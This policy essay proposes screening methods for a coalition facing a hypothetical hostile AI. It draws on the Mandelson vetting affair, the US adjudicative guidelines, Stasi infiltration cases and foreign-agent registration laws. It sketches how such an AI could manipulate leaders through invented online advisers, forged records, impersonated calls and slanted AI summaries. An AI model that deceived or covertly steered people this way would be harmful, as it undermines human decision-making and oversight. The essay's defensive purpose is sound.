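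British convention exempts members of both houses of Parliament, including ministers, from developed vetting, the investigation that officials go through before they can regularly see top-secret material. Canadian members of parliament don't need a clearance either, unless they join the committee that reviews the intelligence services. Opposition leaders can apply for one to read classified reports. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, repeatedly refused, arguing that the secrecy rules would stop him from criticising the government. Two other party leaders, Jagmeet Singh and Elizabeth May, got clearance and read a classified report on foreign interference in June 2024. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led a public inquiry into such interference, recommended in January 2025 that all party leaders in the House of Commons be encouraged, though not required, to get top-secret clearance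 soon after taking the post.

The exemption makes sense because an agency that could bar elected leaders could veto the voters' choice. Some governments use that power. Iran's Guardian Council approved only six of the 80 people who registered for the 2024 presidential election.

A coalition has more freedom than a state to require screening because membership is voluntary. It can make screening a condition of sitting on its council, and should write this into its founding rules before anyone knows whom it will inconvenience. A prime minister whose country joins would still be exempt at home, but would have to be screened to sit on the council. The coalition shouldn't treat a leader's refusal as evidence of hidden influence, since an honest leader might refuse for Poilievre's reason and a compromised one could claim the same reason. It can keep the leader out of closed sessions until they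 agree to be screened.

### The Mandelson case

When Britain appointed Peter Mandelson, a former Labour cabinet minister who sat in the House of Lords, as ambassador to Washington, officials screened someone their own leader had already chosen. The case is the best-documented recent example of such screening because in February 2026 the House of Commons passed a humble address, a motion that requires the government to hand over papers.

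In November 2024 Simon Case, then head of the civil service, advised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, that it was safest to obtain a political appointee's clearance before announcing the appointment. Starmer received a report on the risks to the government's reputation, and on 20 December he announced Mandelson's appointment without saying that it depended on vetting. Checks on Mandelson's business interests were also unfinished. The Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026) includes a press line from that day describing them as "ongoing", and three days later an official was still asking whether Mandelson had returned the forms.

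Officials had not even agreed that he needed vetting, and their accounts of the argument differ. Oliver Robbins became the top official at the Foreign Office in January 2025. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 21 April, he said he had heard on arrival that the Cabinet Office considered vetting unnecessary for a peer and that the Foreign Office had insisted on it. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 23 April, Catherine Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, described emails in which the Foreign Office asked whether the exemption for peers applied and a Cabinet Office security official advised vetting him. According to a Foreign Office letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), both sides had raised doubts before they settled the question on 23 December, after the announcement.

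While the vetting went on, the Foreign Office let Mandelson into its main building unaccompanied and gave him access to material classified up to Secret. Starmer's office kept phoning for updates. Robbins told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the callers asked when Mandelson would get clearance, never whether he would.

The UK Government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) includes a blank copy of the form on which vetting officers rate their concern as low, moderate or high, and then recommend approval, approval with risk management, or denial. In Mandelson's case the officer reported high concern and recommended denial. United Kingdom Security Vetting sent the Foreign Office a summary of about ten pages on 28 January 2025. The summary also called the case "very borderline", according to Beyond the Vote, and recommended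 robust risk management.

The next day Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's director of security, briefed Robbins in person. Neither had read the summary, though Collard's staff had described it to him orally. Robbins recalls hearing that the case was borderline and the agency was "leaning against" clearance, but that the department could manage the risks, which did not concern Mandelson's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Robbins accepted the advice, and the Foreign Office granted clearance. Nobody took a formal note of the meeting, although Collard recorded the decision and some of the safeguards in an email.

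In September 2025 Bloomberg published new details about Mandelson and Epstein. Starmer told the Commons that the appointment had followed full due process, then sacked Mandelson. According to Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026), Starmer later said that his staff had questioned Mandelson before the appointment and that Mandelson had not answered truthfully. Also in September, Collard read the agency's summary, which recommended denying clearance, but Starmer didn't learn of the recommendation for another seven months.

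Starmer learned of it only because Little had to collect papers for the Commons. She asked Robbins for the summary in mid-March 2026, but he declined. She then got it from the vetting agency, read it at the end of the month, took legal advice and told Starmer on 14 April. According to the note of their meeting, he had not known that a department could grant clearance against the agency's advice. The Foreign Office later told MPs that such decisions were "unusual but not exceptional", happening more than once a month, and that it kept no comprehensive figures.

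Within a week of the meeting, the government had sacked Robbins and suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule the agency. It later extended the suspension to all departments, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (2026) reports. Starmer also asked Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, to review the vetting system. The government expected him to finish by about July and promised to publish a summary. It had not published one by 16 October, and in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026) the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, said she didn't understand the delay. No findings appear to have come out by early December, so it is unclear whether departments will get the power back.

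Starmer has since resigned, partly because of the affair. Police arrested Mandelson in February 2026 on suspicion of misconduct in public office. According to The Irish Times' *Peter Mandelson* (2026), they had not charged him by late November, and he denies the allegations.

### Robbins's defence

Robbins argues that the Foreign Office did not overrule anyone, because the agency only makes recommendations and the department decides. He is right about the rules, as Little confirmed that the agency's advice was not binding on several departments, including the Foreign Office. The government had agreed to this when it centralised vetting, because almost everyone at the Foreign Office needs the highest clearance. Little also told the Foreign Affairs Committee that she thought officials had followed due process.

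There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The UK Government's *SVAP Tailored Review 2019* (2019), a review of the panel that hears vetting appeals, argues that an organisation should always "own" its vetting decisions because it bears the risk. A vetting officer also gets more blame for clearing a spy than for rejecting a good ambassador.

But the form already had a box for approval with risk management, which was essentially what the Foreign Office decided on, and the vetting officer had not chosen it. Someone senior needed to read the officer's reasons to disagree responsibly with that judgement. Robbins replied that in 25 years the only agency documents he had seen were those he had filled in about himself, and that candidates would stop confiding in vetting officers if managers could read their files. That is a good reason to let few people read the files, but it doesn't explain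 why the person accountable for the decision shouldn't be one of them.

He also insisted that pressure from Starmer's office had not affected the decision, and pointed out that blaming it would have made his week easier. He may well be right, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and there is no record of his reasoning to check. In July 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee reported finding no audit trail for the appointment and no evidence of what the safeguards were. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence services, called it "not acceptable" to overrule security advice to suit another objective, according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*. A court might have tested his defence, but the government reportedly settled Robbins's legal claim. The Empty City's *The curious incident of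 the settlement of the Robbins claim* (2026) describes this as paying a large amount to get rid of a judicial review.

### Four designs for a screening body

A coalition has at least four ways to organise its screening. None has a track record against a hostile AI, so the comparison below rests mostly on reasoning.

| Design | Who could capture it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body | Whoever pays it or appoints its head | Salaries, training and waiting time |
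| A mixed panel with a member from each faction | Whoever picks the chair or prepares the papers | Senior people's time, and frequent deadlock |
| Pairs of factions screening each other | Either faction, if the hostile AI already steers it | Little money but a lot of goodwill |
| A panel drawn by lot | Whoever controls the list of names, the draw or the expert advice | Training new people for every panel |

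An outside body has the most expertise, but experts are scarce. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the agency had 877 full-time staff in November 2022 and needed 1,145. It was then processing 11,700 developed vetting cases, and the Cabinet Office had written off £2.5 million on a failed IT upgrade. A coalition with forty leaders would need only a handful of investigators, but it would face the same temptation to skip checks when the queue grows. Using an outside body would also put every faction's secrets in one place.

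An outside body doesn't necessarily have power either. The *Security Vetting Appeal Panel terms of reference* (2024) let Britain's panel advise departments but not replace their decisions. The panel hears from people who were refused a clearance or lost one, so nobody brings it a case like Mandelson's, in which the only person directly affected was happy with the result.

Mixed panels resemble election counts, where rival parties watch the same ballots. They are harder to dismiss as a purge because every faction is represented. But their members have their own ambitions, and one of them can leak a file or delay a rival's clearance. The Foreign Affairs Committee, which is also cross-party, asked for a public hearing with every political nominee for ambassador and the power to veto the appointment. The government has agreed only to discuss a new form of scrutiny.

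Two factions that screen each other can agree to be lenient, or one can retaliate when the other finds something. If the hostile AI steers one faction, it can also read the other's files. A ring would work better than pairs. If the greens screen the unions, the unions screen the liberals and the liberals screen the greens, no faction judges the people who are judging it. But a steered faction could still read another's files, so this design suits small coalitions that lack the resources for anything else.

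Choosing the panel by lot makes it hard to buy a verdict in advance, because nobody knows who will sit. Classical Athens examined incoming officials before juries chosen this way. If the coalition draws seven people from a list of 60, and the hostile AI already controls six of the 60, the AI has about a one in 1,000 chance of controlling a majority of the panel and a 54% chance of controlling at least one member. A draw therefore protects the verdict much better than it protects the secrets, so panel members should see only what they need to decide. The coalition should also draw the panel late and have it finish within days, before the AI can influence its members.

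A combination is probably best. Two or three outside investigators, paid in advance, would gather the evidence, and a panel drawn by lot from all factions would judge it. The council could still go against the panel, since it has to live with the consequences, but it would have to do so publicly.

### Rules for the screeners

The coalition should finish screening people before it announces their appointments. Robbins said that if he had refused clearance, ministers would have faced a very difficult problem, and that withdrawing the nomination would have damaged relations with Washington. Britain now requires political ambassadors to pass vetting before the government announces them. For elected posts, the coalition would have to screen candidates before the vote, which means paying to screen the losers too. It could spend less by giving every candidate a short check and only the winner a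 full one before taking office, as long as members know before the vote that the result depends on the full check.

Every faction should go through the same checks, to the same depth. The coalition's founders and best-known figures are the most likely to ask for an exception, and they are also the people a hostile AI would most likely target. The argument for skipping Mandelson's vetting was that he was a peer and already well known. The coalition can draw lots to set the screening order, so that nobody takes going first as a sign of suspicion.

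When the council overrides the panel, it should record what the panel recommended, who decided otherwise and why, whether they read the report, and which safeguards they imposed. It should then show the record to someone outside the chain of command, such as a retired judge with no role in the coalition. Thornberry suggested to Robbins that he could have told his superiors there had been a difficulty without saying what it was. Robbins answered that even this would have breached the candidate's trust. A coalition can avoid this problem by telling candidates at the start that one named outsider will see any override. The outsider should also check after a few months that the safeguards exist, and publish the number of overrides each year. If the Foreign Office had kept such a count, Starmer could hardly have been unaware of the practice.

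### Protecting the screeners

Screeners are a target because their files list people's debts, affairs and family problems. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people from its background-investigation databases. A hostile AI that got into the coalition's files would learn which leaders were under suspicion and how to put pressure on the others.

Well-funded governments still struggle to secure their computers. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian news report based on Reuters, describes two British pilot projects that used AI to find and help fix 1,352 weaknesses in the code of 18 government departments. One weakness could have let an outsider run malicious code in a public service. The government said it had fixed all the critical ones and had seen no sign that anyone had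 exploited them. But an attacker with similar tools could search a coalition's systems just as thoroughly.

A hostile AI could interfere with screening more easily through messages and calls. The British vetting agency passes files through a secure portal, but in September 2025 it emailed documents from Mandelson's file to the Foreign Office at the department's request. Calls from Starmer's office came so often that Robbins doubted anyone had logged them all. Those calls were genuine, but an AI could imitate a leader's aide and make similar ones, and staff used to constant chasing would have little reason to be suspicious. Screeners should therefore accept an instruction to hurry, narrow or drop a case only in person, and should write down who gave it.

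The screeners' own AI tools could steer them in the same way a leader's assistant could steer the leader. A tool that condenses a leader's file into ten pages can leave out a payment or describe a serious concern as minor. People can do this without bad intent. A recommendation to deny clearance reached Robbins as "leaning against" after only two oral briefings. Panel members should read the original documents for anything that could decide the case. If they use AI to find passages in a long file, it should run on a computer with no network connection, and a person should check a sample of the pages it did not select.

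The draw, the interview with the leader, the panel's discussion and vote, and the record of any override should be done entirely on paper and in person. Numbered balls in a bag are enough for the draw, with a witness from each faction. Phones should stay outside the room. A single paper copy of the file, with numbered pages, can be kept in a safe that needs two keys, held by different factions. When a reference or former employer matters to the outcome, an investigator should visit them, because the hostile AI could answer a call or an email in their place.

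All this is slow, and it is expensive if the panel has to travel. The coalition can save some time and money by using ordinary computers for scheduling and searching public records. Paper can burn, and a panel member can copy it by hand. The investigators also need screening, which members of an earlier panel can do. The first panel will have no predecessor, so the coalition will have to trust the draw that selected it.

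A panel that meets in person needs a written record. Collard and Robbins met face to face, and more than a year later MPs were still trying to establish what one had told the other. Before the panel leaves the room, one member should write out the decision and the reasons by hand, and all seven should sign it.

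## Background checks on leaders and their advisers

The investigators who prepare a case for the panel will probably start with the leader's past. The best-documented way to examine someone's past is the US security clearance check. The US government requires it for people who see secrets and for anyone in a "sensitive position", a job in which someone could seriously harm national security even without seeing secrets. A coalition leader could likewise do harm through decisions rather than leaks.

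### How a clearance works

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, divides personnel vetting into six steps. The process begins with a job offer and ends with automated checks that continue while the person stays in the post. A coalition would mainly need to copy the steps in between.

The applicant first fills in a questionnaire about homes, jobs, education, relatives, police records, debts, foreign travel and foreign contacts. According to Walsh and colleagues' *Guide to Completing the Vetting Questionnaire*, the history of homes and jobs must have no gaps, and personal references can't be relatives, co-workers or anyone named elsewhere on the form. Applicants must list foreigners to whom they are "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". The deputy chief of staff has such a bond with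 the invented engineer who advises her, but she would have to list him only if she thought he was foreign. The guide also suggests that applicants who lack a contact's details should check whether the person counts as a close contact. A coalition should instead treat a trusted adviser's lack of a known address as a reason to ask about him.

Officials then check credit, identity, citizenship and police databases, and an investigator compares the questionnaire with other records. The agency that conducts over 95% of US background investigations has begun to automate some of this work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and bring them to a human. Automation saves time, but a hostile AI could tailor false records to whatever the software accepts.

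The investigator also interviews the applicant about gaps and contradictions, and may talk to employers, neighbours, friends and family. US interviews can be done by phone or video, but a coalition should hold them in person. Other people's accounts matter more when the leader may not know that an AI is influencing them. A driver or former secretary may remember that the leader kept quoting someone who never came to the office. Some agencies also use a polygraph test, but it is designed only to detect lies.

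Investigators pass the file to an adjudicator at the agency that wants to employ the person, and the adjudicator decides the case, Walsh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites official figures from early 2025, when the fastest 90% of first-time top-secret cases took 206 days on average, against a target of 114. Because of such delays, agencies often grant interim access, which can outlast its purpose. The same article cites an MS Now report that Natalie Harp, one of President Trump's closest aides, worked in the White House for over a year without completing the clearance process. She has since received a clearance.

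### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Each of its 13 guidelines sets out a concern, conditions that may disqualify an applicant, and conditions that may mitigate the concern. The questions in this table are newly adapted from the guidelines for use by a coalition, and nobody has tested them.

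| Guideline | Question about AI influence | Does it translate? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Has the leader knowingly helped the hostile AI? | Partly, since it catches only witting helpers |
| B. Foreign influence | Who influences the leader's decisions without anyone in the coalition having met them? | Yes, without the word "foreign" |
| C. Foreign preference | Has the leader secretly put the hostile AI's interests before the coalition's? | Barely |
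| D. Sexual behaviour | Could someone blackmail the leader with intimate messages or images? | Partly, though the images may be fake |
| E. Personal conduct | Did the leader answer investigators truthfully and completely? | Yes, but an unwitting leader passes |
| F. Financial considerations | Does the leader owe or receive money that nobody can trace to a known person? | Yes |
| G. Alcohol consumption | None | No |
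| H. Drug involvement | None | No |
| I. Psychological conditions | None | No, because a diagnosis is not evidence of influence |
| J. Criminal conduct | Could someone blackmail the leader over an offence? | Only as far as blackmail |
| K. Handling protected information | Has the leader put confidential papers into an unapproved AI tool? | Yes |
| L. Outside activities | Which institutes, boards and publications does the leader work for, and who has met the people behind them? | Yes |
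| M. Use of information technology | Who besides the leader can change what the leader's devices and assistants show? | Only in reverse |

Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers divided allegiance and any situation in which a foreign interest could manipulate or pressure the applicant. Contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague can count "regardless of method", so a friendship conducted entirely by text can count. But the contact must be a person who lives in a foreign country or is a citizen of one, so contact with an AI posing as a compatriot does not count. Casual and infrequent contact mitigates the concern, which a hostile AI could exploit by spreading its advice among ten invented acquaintances who each write to the leader twice a year. The coalition should therefore compare contacts with one another to see, for example, whether several made the same recommendation in the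 same month.

Under the foreign preference guideline, adjudicators look for people who put another country first, for instance by seeking political office there or hiding a foreign passport. Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone unless it conflicts with US interests or the person tried to conceal it. An AI can't grant citizenship, so a coalition could use only the part about serving another party's interests, which is hard to apply. A leader who argues for a settlement with a hostile AI may be serving it or may just want a settlement. If the coalition treated that opinion as evidence, it would soon be screening for dissent. Hiding who drafted the proposal would be stronger evidence that the leader was serving the AI.

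The financial guideline covers debts, which may tempt people to take money, and unexplained wealth, which may mean they already have. A legal source of income mitigates the concern about wealth. The invented foundation that funds a leader's research institute would raise no concern under this guideline, because its grants are legal and never enter the leader's own account. A background check can establish what the leader owns, owes and earns, but tracing a donor's money to its origin requires a separate investigation.

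The guideline on outside activities is the easiest to adapt. It covers paid and unpaid work for foreign governments, organisations and individuals, and for domestic organisations that discuss or publish on defence, intelligence or foreign affairs. A coalition could substitute its own subjects. A seat on an advisory board gives the people who run the board a reason to send the leader material every month. Applicants can mitigate the concern by giving up the activity once they learn of the conflict, which would often be enough for a coalition too.

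The guideline on information technology, which sounds the most relevant, concerns people who misuse computers, for example by breaking into a system or installing forbidden software. A leader who uses an approved assistant exactly as instructed raises no concern under it, even if the assistant effectively decides every vote. One mitigating condition is that the misuse was minor and served only efficiency, and almost anyone who pasted a confidential memo into a chatbot would claim this. The coalition has to ask how the software may be affecting the leader, which the guideline does not cover.

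The guidelines suit an older idea of how spies recruit people. Kremidas-Courtney contrasts the traditional levers of money, ideology, compromise and ego with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, which include reciprocation and liking. Investigators can find debts and guilty secrets, but they are much less likely to find that an aide feels she owes something to a man who has given her two years of free advice.

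### Weighing the whole person

Adjudicators weigh favourable and unfavourable information about the applicant's life together, an approach known in the directive as the whole-person concept, rather than adding up the guidelines like points. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, why the person did it, whether they understood what they were involved in and whether it is likely to happen again. They resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. They can approve, refuse, approve with a warning, or approve with conditions such as extra monitoring or restricted access.

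Ignorance can count in an applicant's favour, as when someone joined a group without knowing its unlawful aims and left on finding out. That is reasonable when judging character, but influence is no less harmful when the leader is unaware of it. The panel should therefore decide separately whether the leader did anything wrong and whether the influence is continuing. A leader who did nothing wrong may still have to give up an adviser or an assistant.

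A coalition shouldn't copy the rule that doubt counts against the applicant. That rule would let a hostile AI get rid of any leader it disliked by sending them suspicious messages and unexplained gifts. When the evidence is weak, it is safer to impose conditions on a leader than to remove them.

The deputy chief of staff has no foreign contacts that she knows of, and no debts, outside jobs or security violations, so an adjudicator who followed the directive would almost certainly clear her. But if a coalition's investigator went through her last few energy memos and asked where each argument came from, she would probably mention the engineer and admit that she had never met him. The investigator should ask about particular memos because a general question about influence may get the kind of answer the analysts gave in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues.

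### Günter Guillaume

In 1956 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, sent Günter Guillaume and his wife to West Germany to spy on the Social Democratic Party. He posed as a refugee and then, according to the archive site Stasi-Mediathek, worked for ten years as a party official in the state of Hesse. He joined the Chancellery in 1970 and became Chancellor Willy Brandt's personal aide in 1972. Police arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned less than two weeks later.

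Walter Scheel, Brandt's foreign minister, recalls in an interview published by German History in Documents and Images that Brandt was looking for an adviser on party matters and that Georg Leber, a senior Social Democrat from Hesse, suggested Guillaume. Deutschlandmuseum's *A spy at the heart of the West German government* reports that West German foreign intelligence had suspected Guillaume while he still lived in the East, and advised against his appointment to the Chancellery in 1969. Horst Ehmke, who chose him, denied ignoring warnings from the domestic intelligence service, according to a press caption on Google Arts & Culture.

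Counter-intelligence officers eventually identified Guillaume from intercepted radio messages in which East Berlin wished an agent a happy birthday and congratulated him on the birth of a son. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Guillaume Affair (April/May 1974)*, Chancellor Brandt heard of the suspicion in May 1973 but kept Guillaume as an aide for almost another year.

Guillaume's record in the West was largely genuine. He had done the party work, and the colleagues who praised him presumably meant it. Years of good work strongly suggest that someone is able, but they are only weak evidence of loyalty. The evidence against Guillaume came from his life before he arrived and from the Stasi's messages, and Leber could not have known about either. A coalition should therefore find out how an adviser first appeared and who knew them before that, even if a colleague recommends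 them warmly.

Walter Scheel thought that the East German spy Günter Guillaume had ended up beside Willy Brandt "rather by chance", since nobody expected Brandt to become chancellor when Guillaume moved to West Germany in 1956. A hostile AI could cultivate hundreds of junior organisers and wait to see which of them rose. The coalition should therefore vet advisers again whenever they move closer to a leader, even if they passed when they joined.

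### Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme

Stasi informers also led parts of the opposition that helped end communist rule in East Germany. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer known for defending dissidents and conscientious objectors, led Democratic Awakening, a new party allied with the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. In March 1990, shortly before East Germany's first free parliamentary election, files in Rostock showed that he had informed for the Stasi since the 1960s. He denied it at first, then confessed and resigned four days before the vote, in which his party won 0.9%.

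Ibrahim Böhme helped found the East German Social Democrats in 1989 and was their leading candidate in the 1990 election. Shortly after the vote, *Der Spiegel* published accusations by former Stasi officers that he had been an informer. He gave up the party leadership but denied the accusations until he died. The poet Reiner Kunze, whom Böhme had befriended, found the informer's reports in his own Stasi file and published extracts later in 1990.

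Both men had excellent opposition credentials. Schnur had represented dissidents in court, and he had also reported on his clients to the Stasi. A record of opposition makes a person attractive to the adversary as well as to the coalition, so it can't replace screening. The new parties had grown out of small circles of friends, where questions about someone's past may have seemed too much like the Stasi's methods. A coalition that opposes a manipulative AI could easily feel the same reluctance to ask.

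The proof came from the Stasi's files, which citizens had secured after occupying its offices, and from former officers who were willing to talk. A hostile AI has no former officers to question, and it may keep no records that a person can read. Any apparent AI records the coalition obtained might be forgeries meant to ruin an honest leader. Investigators would do better to ask the leader's former clients, friends and colleagues whether private plans ever reached the other side, and who had known about them. One account proves little, but if several people who don't know each other name the same person, the panel should take it seriously.

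### The NATO intern

In July 2026 Belgian police arrested a Canadian intern in the IT department of NATO's military headquarters in Mons. Prosecutors charged her with espionage and membership of a criminal organisation. Investigators suspected her of working for China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Arrested Canadian NATO intern suspected of spying for China, sources say*. The charges remain unproven.

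NATO leaves the vetting of interns to their home countries. *What we know about the Canadian intern accused of spying on NATO* (Trinh and Hanes, 2026) reports that Canada's intelligence service vetted the intern before her internship. The foreign ministry then granted her clearance, as the public safety minister later confirmed, according to *Security screening mostly 'unimpeachable' but 'there are gaps'* (Baxter, 2026). But court records showed that in 2023 Canada's Public Service Commission found that a woman officials believe to be the suspect had committed fraud while applying for a job with the border agency. *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says* (CityNews, 2026) adds that a court dismissed her challenge to the finding in 2024.

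David Morrison, an adviser to the prime minister, told MPs that when the Canadian woman accused of spying at NATO headquarters was cleared, online searches were "not part of the system at the time", according to Juno News' *Carney adviser admits government failed to Google accused NATO spy*. They have since been added. Gokmen (2026), in *CBC News identifies Canadian woman accused of spying at NATO HQ*, describes how journalists identified her within days from her social media profiles, her graduate thesis and the court case.

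A search would have revealed evidence of dishonesty but not of espionage, and an adjudicator might still have cleared her because she had written a letter of apology. The government also had the fraud finding in its own files and could have caught it without an internet search if its departments had shared such information, as Morrison now recommends. Her conduct at work eventually exposed her. The Brussels Times' *Who is the intern accused of spying at NATO in Belgium?* cites a report that she had shown excessive curiosity about colleagues and tended to enter areas she wasn't authorised to visit.

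A coalition can avoid the simplest omissions with a one-page checklist on which each investigator signs for the checks they made. It should include searching the internet under every name the person uses (the suspect apparently used three), searching court records, and asking each member organisation whether it has ever disciplined the person. These checks are quick, but a hostile AI can fill the internet with false material, so investigators should confirm anything damaging they find and shouldn't be much reassured if they find nothing.

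### How forged histories weaken record checks

Several records that agree are stronger evidence than one if they have separate origins. Suppose an investigator thinks each record has a one in ten chance of being false. If the records are independent, the chance that three are all false is one in 1,000. If a single forger could have produced all three, the chance may be as high as one in ten, and finding twenty more records that the same forger could have produced would hardly reduce it.

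The dates on an online profile or blog prove nothing, because anyone can put "2014" on a page written yesterday. A hostile AI could also break into a badly protected database and add a false degree, or use the identity of a real person with a suitable career. It could use the same methods to invent a debt or criminal conviction for an honest leader.

Investigators should ask how old the physical copy of a record is, whatever date is printed on it. A staff directory that has sat in a library since 1998, or a newspaper on microfilm, existed before any AI could have forged it, and replacing it now would take a person with access to the shelf. The investigator has to see the original because a scan sent by email could itself be forged. This approach favours older people with settled lives. A 26-year-old organiser may have almost no paper records, and a refugee's may be impossible to obtain. In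 such cases, investigators would have to rely on people who knew them, such as a teacher, a landlord or a former flatmate.

### Vetting an adviser known only online

Suppose the investigators now look into the retired engineer, without knowing whether he exists. The deputy chief of staff gives them the engineer's email address and phone number, a link to his professional profile, and the names of two former colleagues.

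The investigator should ask to meet the adviser in person within a week or two, and offer to travel to wherever he lives. A video call is not a substitute, because AI can generate a face and a voice. At the meeting, the adviser shows an identity document, puts his phone away and talks for an hour or two. The investigator brings printed copies of his old messages, asks why he gave the advice he did and, with his permission, photographs him. A hostile AI could hire an actor, but the actor would have to master two years of correspondence about energy policy and answer follow-up questions without help.

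The two colleagues he named may be invented too, so the investigator should find other people who worked at the same power station, perhaps through a trade union or a pensioners' club, and visit them. Each can suggest someone else to talk to, and after two or three referrals the investigator will be meeting people the AI could hardly have prepared. The investigator should show them the photograph before mentioning the name. If the AI is using a real engineer's identity, his old colleagues will confirm his career but won't recognise the man in the photograph.

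A person needs to confirm the subject's work history. The investigator can visit the personnel office and ask someone there to look up his job title and dates in the original files. If the employer has closed, the investigator can ask former colleagues about something that isn't in his online profile, such as an accident or an unpopular manager, and then ask him about it. He may have forgotten one of these things, but if he remembers nothing that his colleagues remember, he probably wasn't there.

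These checks might take three or four days per adviser, plus travel, so a coalition can't run them on everyone its leaders know online. Investigators could ask each leader and senior aide to name the people who influenced their last five important decisions, then check only those whom nobody in the coalition has met in person.

Some honest advisers can't meet an investigator because they are ill or live under a government that would punish them. Someone the coalition trusts might be able to visit them and confirm only that they exist and have the experience they claim. If an adviser refuses even that, the refusal doesn't prove anything, but the deputy should stop using his advice unless a known expert independently agrees with it. Nobody elected the adviser, so the coalition needs far less evidence to drop him than to remove a leader.

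Even if the engineer passes every check, the coalition knows only that he is real and had the career he describes. He could be repeating what an AI assistant tells him, or writing for a client he has misidentified. The investigator should ask who sees his drafts, whether anyone pays him, and why he first contacted the deputy.

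## Requiring leaders and advisers to declare who directs them

A coalition can require every leader and senior aide to declare in writing who pays, instructs and helps them. It can then learn about an adviser's drafts and payments earlier than an investigator, who can ask about them only after somebody has noticed the adviser. Several governments require similar disclosures from people who do political work for foreign interests. Their laws allow the work but punish people who fail to disclose it or lie about it.

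### The US Foreign Agents Registration Act

Legal scholars Draffen and Ng (2020), who compared the American act with Australia's, start with who has to register, because this determines how far such a law reaches. In the United States, registration first requires a foreign principal, which can be a government, a political party, a company or other organisation based abroad, or an individual living there.

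The person must also act as the principal's agent. This includes employees, contractors, and anyone who acts at the principal's request, even without a contract or payment. In 1982 a federal appeals court interpreted "request" as something between a command and a plea. The act also covers people who take instructions from an intermediary that a foreign principal largely funds or controls.

Finally, the agent must do work the act covers in the United States: political activity, public relations or political consulting, handling money for the principal, or representing it before the government. Political activity means anything the agent believes or intends will influence American officials or the public on policy. The definition therefore depends partly on the agent's state of mind, which matters for people who don't know whom they serve.

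FARA exempts diplomats, lawyers representing clients in court, and people doing ordinary commercial, religious or academic work. Since 1995, many lobbyists for foreign companies have also been able to register under a general lobbying law instead. Mondaq's *A History Of FARA Registration* reports that FARA registrations fell sharply when that exemption came in. A coalition should be wary of a similar gap, where leaders skip its form because they have already filled in one for a parliament.

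### The British scheme and its two tiers

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme came into force on 1 July 2025. *Westminster Watch* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, sets out its conditions. The person must have an arrangement with a foreign power, which can be as informal as an exchange of favours. The foreign power must also give a direction, meaning an order or instruction that the person is obliged to follow. Under the political influence tier, the direction must be to influence an election, a government decision, a party or the work of legislators.

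The enhanced tier covers almost any activity, including research and trade, but only for specified foreign powers and the bodies they control. So far the government has specified only Russian and Iranian powers and bodies. Canada's law, which took effect on 4 August 2026, is closer to the political influence tier.

| Law | Who can be the principal | Time allowed for registering | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
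| US act | Foreign governments, parties, organisations and individuals | 10 days, and before acting | Up to 5 years in prison |
| UK political influence tier | Foreign governments, their agencies and governing parties | 28 days | Up to 2 years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |
| UK enhanced tier | Specified Russian and Iranian bodies | 10 days, and before acting | Up to 5 years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |
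| Canadian act | Foreign states and some economic entities | 14 days | Up to C$1 million, or criminal prosecution in serious cases |

The British tests leave out some relationships that a coalition would want to know about. In an example from DLA Piper, a charity that takes money from a foreign power doesn't have to register if its political work is unconnected to the conditions of the funding. The invented foundation that supports a leader's research institute without asking for anything wouldn't have to register either, even if a foreign government ran it.

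### Who registers and who gets prosecuted

The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026) that the British public register had 11 entries on 5 March 2026, eight months after the scheme began. The Home Office's *Impact assessment* had suggested that registrations might fall between the Australian and American numbers, both far higher. But the public register leaves out enhanced-tier registrations unless they involve political influence, and the government can withhold others to protect national security or somebody's safety, so nobody outside government can tell how many people have complied.

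The first annual report should help. Hanson (2026) promised in *Follow-up on FIRS Data Publication* that it would give the numbers of registrations, formal demands for information, charges and convictions, and would appear as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026. The Home Office does not appear to have published it by early December. When an MP asked in April how many prosecutions there had been, Jarvis declined to say until the report was out.

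Canada gives a clearer comparison, though its registry is only a few months old. The government had estimated that 2,422 businesses and individuals would need to register. Global News' *Canada’s new foreign agents database has received just 30 registrations* reports that the registry had received about 30 submissions by the October deadline for existing arrangements. The estimate may be too high, since officials based it partly on Australia's registries. Western Standard's *Foreign influence registry receives only 30 filings* reports that the commissioner, Anton Boegman, doesn't know how many people have arrangements that meet the conditions for registration. Three days after the deadline, the public could see only two entries, neither from the sort of person the law was meant to expose. One came from South Korea's honorary consul in Alberta and the other from someone who had run educational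 events for the US State Department.

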